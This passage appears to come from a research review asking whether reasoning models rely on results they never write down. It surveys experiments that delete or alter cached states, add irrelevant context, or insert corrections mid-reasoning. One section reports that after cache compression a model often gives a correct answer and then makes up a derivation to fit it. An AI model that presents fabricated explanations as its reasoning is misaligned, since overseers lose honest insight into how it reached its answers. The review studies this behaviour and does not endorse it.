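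Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading commercial models would be better at noticing changes, but they couldn't test them because the companies don't let outsiders supply the beginning of a chain of thought. For the same reason, most of the other experiments with edited reasoning used open models, many of them with fewer than 20 billion parameters. A more capable model might solve more of the same problems without its written reasoning, and so recover from more of the edits. It might also recognise that its reasoning had been edited, in which case the experiment would measure how it reacts to tampering.

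## Deleting or changing the prompt and earlier context

Software that manages a long context often changes more than the reasoning text. It may drop old cached states to save memory, leave unrelated conversations in front of a new problem, or let a user correct the question while the model is still working on it. If models depend on fragile results that they haven't written down, these changes should harm performance more than the lost or altered words alone would.

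### Deleting cached states at random

A long chain of thought fills the memory with keys and values, so some systems permanently delete part of this cache as the model writes, leaving the remaining states unchanged. The usual methods score each token by how useful its states are likely to be and keep the states of the highest-scoring tokens. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the whole prompt and randomly chooses which other states to delete, separately in each attention head.

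The experiments used reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and kept about a quarter of a typical chain of thought, or a third for programming. In 60 comparisons with four scoring methods, random deletion was significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one. It roughly matched the strongest scoring method, TriAttention, and scored 1 to 8 percentage points lower than a full cache.

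Keeping the prompt made a much larger difference than choosing which parts of the reasoning to keep:

| What stayed in the cache | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, science | Phi-4-reasoning, mathematics | Phi-4-reasoning, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.9% | 56.2% | 92.2% | 70.7% |
| Prompt and a random sample | 87.4% | 53.0% | 91.0% | 67.8% |
| Prompt and the most recent tokens | 84.3% | 51.9% | 88.4% | 65.8% |
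| A random sample, prompt unprotected | 45.9% | 23.1% | 75.9% | 43.4% |
| The most recent tokens only | 24.6% | 9.3% | 66.5% | 32.3% |

The prompt states the question once, so a model that loses the prompt has lost written information. Wang and colleagues think this loss also explains why earlier benchmarks, including *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025), found that deleting at random was so much worse than deleting by score.

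### Copies in the text and across heads

The random draws repeat as the model writes, so the oldest working thins out fastest. If each round adds $r$ positions and keeps $K$ of the resulting $K + r$, a position survives in one head after $m$ further tokens with probability

$$\left(\frac{K}{K+r}\right)^{m/r} \approx e^{-m/K}.$$

With $K = 1{,}024$, the budget for the mathematics problems, the chance that a given head still holds the position is 37% after 1,024 tokens and under 2% after 4,096. If a layer has eight heads, the chance that at least one still holds it after 4,096 tokens is about 14%.

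Wang and colleagues attribute the small loss of accuracy to redundancy in the text and across attention heads. A model tends to write a value again if it still needs it. Each head also stores its own keys and values for every token, and different heads delete those of different tokens, so a token deleted in one head may remain in another.

Researchers planted a fact such as "Let zq = 4729" in a chain of thought, 1,536 tokens before a question about it, and controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept it. The model gave the number in 3% of trials with the best single head, 60% with two heads, 83% with three and 99% with all eight. Several heads together can therefore preserve a fact that the model could rarely recall from any one of them.

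On real mathematics problems, however, the copies in the text were enough to maintain accuracy. Deleting the same positions from every head, which removes the redundancy across heads, changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

Random deletion destroys information that appears only once. A model given a passcode and asked for it after 57 rounds of random deletion never produced it. R-KV, which scores states and favours keeping those unlike the rest, preserved the passcode in 84% of cases. However, R-KV was no better than random deletion on most of the reasoning tasks.

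This counts against the idea that models rely on a fragile store of unwritten results. Random deletion is as likely to remove an unwritten result as a written one. If solutions often depended on a result the model had computed at one position and never wrote down, accuracy should have collapsed, as it did for the passcode. Either the models seldom needed such results for long, or they wrote them down, recomputed them or passed them on to the states of later tokens.

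The last possibility matters because the surviving states are the original ones and may contain traces of what was deleted, as the summaries' states did in MEMENTO. Random deletion can't rule out that unwritten information is stored across many positions.

### How far information travels after its source is gone

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of dropping earlier tokens, although for an engineering reason. Its method keeps only the prompt and a sliding window of the most recent tokens. With a window of 4,096 tokens and no extra training, Qwen3-1.7B matched its usual performance in about a third of the time. The gain came from generating more tokens in the same time rather than better ones.

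In principle, information can remain available after its original token leaves the window by passing from token to token, as it passed from summary to summary in MEMENTO. With one such step per layer, the information could reach tokens many window lengths away.

To save memory during training, Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to process only the end of each chain of thought. They let the model write up to 16,384 tokens with a window of 2,048, then recomputed its predictions for the last 2,048 tokens from shortened versions of the text. Using only those 2,048 tokens gave clearly different predictions from using the whole text. Using the last 4,096 removed much of the difference, and using the last 8,192 was about as good as using the whole text.

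So information the states carried forward from more than a few windows back had almost no effect on what the model would write next. This is close to a direct test of the disruption hypothesis, because the recomputed states had no trace of the older text. But the measurement is an average over tokens in a small model, and could hide an occasional token for which something computed much earlier mattered a lot.

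They also compared the sliding window with restarts, in which the model reprocesses the prompt plus either its last 256 tokens or a summary of at most 256 tokens. Restarts could reach good accuracy but took longer. Because restarts also kept far less text than the window did, the comparison is weak evidence about whether the old states themselves were useful.

Deleting too much of the cache can make a model write more. Liu and colleagues kept only 128 to 512 tokens in the cache. With a method called KNorm, one distilled DeepSeek model wrote an average of 2,001 tokens per competition problem, compared with 1,727 with the full cache. The 2,048-token limit probably hid part of the increase. In one example, the model kept redefining the quantities in the question and never reached an answer. A model that has lost information it needs may try to rebuild it in writing, sometimes without success.

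### Right answers with faulty derivations

Measuring only accuracy can also miss damage. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) let Qwen3-8B finish its reasoning with a full cache. They then compressed the states of that reasoning, but not those of the question, and had the model write its final answer with an explanation. Most compression methods kept only 256 tokens of the reasoning, but one, KIVI, kept every token and rounded the stored numbers to 2 bits. A language model judged whether each explanation supported its answer, and agreed with a human reader in 94.6% of cases.

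| Treatment of the reasoning | AIME: right answers | AIME: share of those with a faulty explanation | GPQA: right answers | GPQA: share of those with a faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 67.4% | 4.3% | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| KIVI, all tokens at 2 bits | 67.4% | 4.5% | 58.8% | 55.5% |
| SnapKV, 256 tokens | 50.0% | 65.5% | 56.7% | 76.9% |
| LagKV, 256 tokens | 36.3% | 48.3% | 57.9% | 90.2% |
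| No reasoning at all | 18.9% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 40.8% |

Problem difficulty alone does not account for the faulty explanations. The model answered some AIME problems correctly with a sound explanation before SnapKV's deletions, and still answered them correctly afterwards. In 64.8% of these, the explanation became faulty. The corresponding figure for KIVI was 4.2%. In almost all of the faulty SnapKV cases, the model gave the answer and then made up a derivation to fit it.

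"Faithfulness" here mostly means that an explanation supports the answer, not that it describes how the model found it. The result is still informative about unwritten reasoning, because after the deletions removed steps the model had written, the remaining states were usually not enough for it to write a sound derivation again. If the model had an unwritten copy of the argument, that copy was usually lost or unusable.

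KIVI's result fits less well with the idea that small changes to a model's states ruin its reasoning. Rounding alters every number used to compute later tokens, yet it made no measurable difference on AIME. On a test of retrieval from long texts, however, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 64.3%.

The gap between answers and explanations may be specific to this set-up. When Ai and colleagues compressed the cache while the model was reasoning, as real systems do, accuracy with SnapKV on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME fell from 56.7% to 26.7%, but none of the eight right answers had a faulty explanation. When a model has to reason with a damaged cache, the damage mostly shows up as wrong answers. The model can give a right answer with a faulty explanation when it has already found that answer using the full cache.

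### When the prompt's states stop being needed

Losing the whole prompt is disastrous, but a model doesn't need all of the prompt's states at every layer. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) let the model write a chosen number of tokens, then replaced the prompt's states from a chosen layer upwards with either zeros or the states of a blank prompt. The blank prompt had the same chat formatting, but with the letter "a" repeated in place of the question.

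Qwen3-4B normally solved 90% of a sample of grade-school problems. It still solved 88% when blank states replaced its own in the top six of its 36 layers from the first token, but only 48% when zeros replaced them. When the replacement began three layers lower, and only after the model had written 25 tokens, it solved 87% with blank states.

The top layers therefore depend on having something that looks like a prompt, but depend little on its content. This fits the architecture, since a result stored near the top can affect only the few layers above it. The content mattered in the lower layers, where states from a different programming task did more harm than blank ones.

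The collapse with zeros shows that crude deletion can be misleading. Blank states contain no more information about the problem than zeros do, so losing that information can't explain the extra 40 points lost with zeros. The extra loss came from giving the model states unlike any in its training.

The experiment gives less clear evidence of how soon the model can do without the prompt. With zeros from layer 27 up, accuracy reached 87% only when the replacement came after about 170 tokens. But the median solution was 147 tokens long, so the model had already finished most of the problems with its prompt intact. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tested only models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on fairly short solutions.

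### Irrelevant context shortens the reasoning

Adding text can affect a model's reasoning even when nothing is missing. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems in four settings: alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem in an earlier turn, and together with a second problem in the same message. The table shows the change in reasoning length on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, then the change in accuracy in percentage points.

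| Model | After Shakespeare | After an earlier problem | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43%, −6.7 | −40%, −7.5 | −30%, −12.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −32%, −5.7 | −19%, −1.7 | −39%, −19.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −51%, −9.8 | −18%, −4.5 | −28%, −9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −14%, −2.5 | −6%, −0.3 | −41%, −15.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −21%, −4.0 | +3%, −2.0 | −34%, −9.8 |

The largest reduction was Gemini's, which wrote 74% less on graduate-level science questions after an earlier turn, while its accuracy fell by less than one point. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less after Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell by almost 21 points. Much of what a model leaves out may therefore be unnecessary, but not always. In a closer test of two models, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems.

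Most of the evidence suggests that changing the context affects when the model stops writing. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner after an extract from Shakespeare, but it wrote 36% less after that point, mainly because it skipped checks. Rodionov and colleagues read its reasoning and found no sign that it had misunderstood the task. It briefly noted that the extract was irrelevant and continued with the problem.

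They confirmed this by holding the reasoning text fixed. They took chains of thought written after the Shakespeare extract, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. With the 16,000 tokens, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often. It rated its confidence in the same unfinished solution higher when the extract was present.

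The irrelevant text must act through the model's internal states here, because the question and the reasoning so far are identical. But it changes whether the model stops or checks its work, which is different from destroying an intermediate result. There is also no sign that the missing steps moved into the activations. If they had, accuracy on hard problems should have held up, but it did not.

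In a nearly direct test of the disruption hypothesis, Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to finished reasoning that the model had written after the extract. They then either kept the extract or removed it, in which case the model continued from states recomputed without it. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extract removed than with it kept, at 71.8% versus 68.3% for Gemma and 69.3% versus 68.5% for Qwen3.5. If changing earlier context disrupted unwritten work, removal should have lowered accuracy.

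Stopping early explains only part of the lost accuracy. After fine-tuning on examples with irrelevant context, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model wrote almost as much with 32,000 irrelevant tokens as without them. Its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% when those tokens were Shakespeare text, and to 89.8% when they were a series of unrelated turns. A crowded context therefore also makes each step less reliable. Worse unwritten computation could be part of the cause, but the experiment included no measurements of the model's internals, so ordinary distraction explains the result equally well.

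### New information in the middle of reasoning

A correction that arrives while a model is reasoning creates the opposite risk, that the model keeps relying on outdated results. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on mathematics and programming. For the mathematics, they changed a value in each problem, let the model reason for a while, and then inserted an update into its chain of thought that restored the original value, so the correct answer was the one to the original problem.

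The models might have remembered the original answers from training. To check, the researchers gave them the changed problems without any update, and the models almost never gave the original answers.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning. When it came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. In one programming problem, the update changed the lowest possible jury score from 0 to 1. The model noticed the conflict, went back and forth between the two versions and carried on with its old approach, even though it had been told to expect updates.

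An update leaves the model's earlier reasoning in place, both as text and as cached states. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model was following what it had written or results it had computed but not written down.

The remedy suggests that unwritten results from the old problem were not the main cause of the loss on easy tasks. Wu and colleagues added a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated the loss on grade-school problems and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and a different wording worked equally well. If the unwritten results had been the main cause, confirming the source of the update should have helped little. On AIME and programming problems, part of the loss remained.

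With that sentence, the models also needed fewer tokens in most cases than a restart would have taken, so they could reuse some of their earlier work. Wu and colleagues also saw how much the models depended on writing. When the researchers cut the reasoning short early on a hard problem and demanded an answer, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. On programming problems, some reasoned in code comments.

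Later tests found similar problems in other settings. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents that browse the web. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when users changed their minds late, because they could repair what they had already done. Smaller models did best when the change came early, which the paper attributes partly to stale assumptions. *EchoChain* (2026) interrupted voice assistants mid-answer, and no model passed more than half of 200 conversations. Control conversations without the interruption suggested that the interruption caused many of the failures. In *DeltaLogic* (2026), small models often kept their old conclusion after a minimal change to a premise, even if they reasoned well from fixed premises.

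### What carries over from the old version

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined where outdated answers come from. They repeatedly assigned new values to a variable and asked for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. The model made almost no errors on equally long texts without reassignments, so length was not the cause.

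When the model gave an old value in conversations about a user's preferences, it still represented the current one but failed to select it. A linear probe at the answer position assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%, compared with 3 to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Of the attention that went to old and current values together, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher in these wrong answers than in right ones.

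To test whether this attention caused the errors, the researchers took 120 failed prompts and made counterparts in which the earlier values belonged to other variables. Copying the keys of the old values from the successful runs into the failed ones closed 49% of the gap in the model's preference for the right answer. Copying the keys of the current value made things worse. The model was misled mainly because it could find the outdated statements, which were still in the prompt in plain text.

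In Pythia-160M, a very small model, replacing the key at the update corrected 92.8% of errors when the question came immediately afterwards. It corrected only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value. Later text can therefore undo a repair to the model's internal state, even if the earlier text is unchanged.

Stronger models can fail in the same way when the history is complicated. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol (Astra's predecessor) and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space on 9 others. When they replaced the history with a correct statement of the current state, both models answered all 40 correctly.

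That replacement is an ideal form of compaction. It removed nearly all the earlier context, along with anything the models might have computed from it, and performance rose because the new text contained the information needed to answer the questions. An ordinary summary would help as much only if its writer had tracked the operations correctly, which the models had failed to do.
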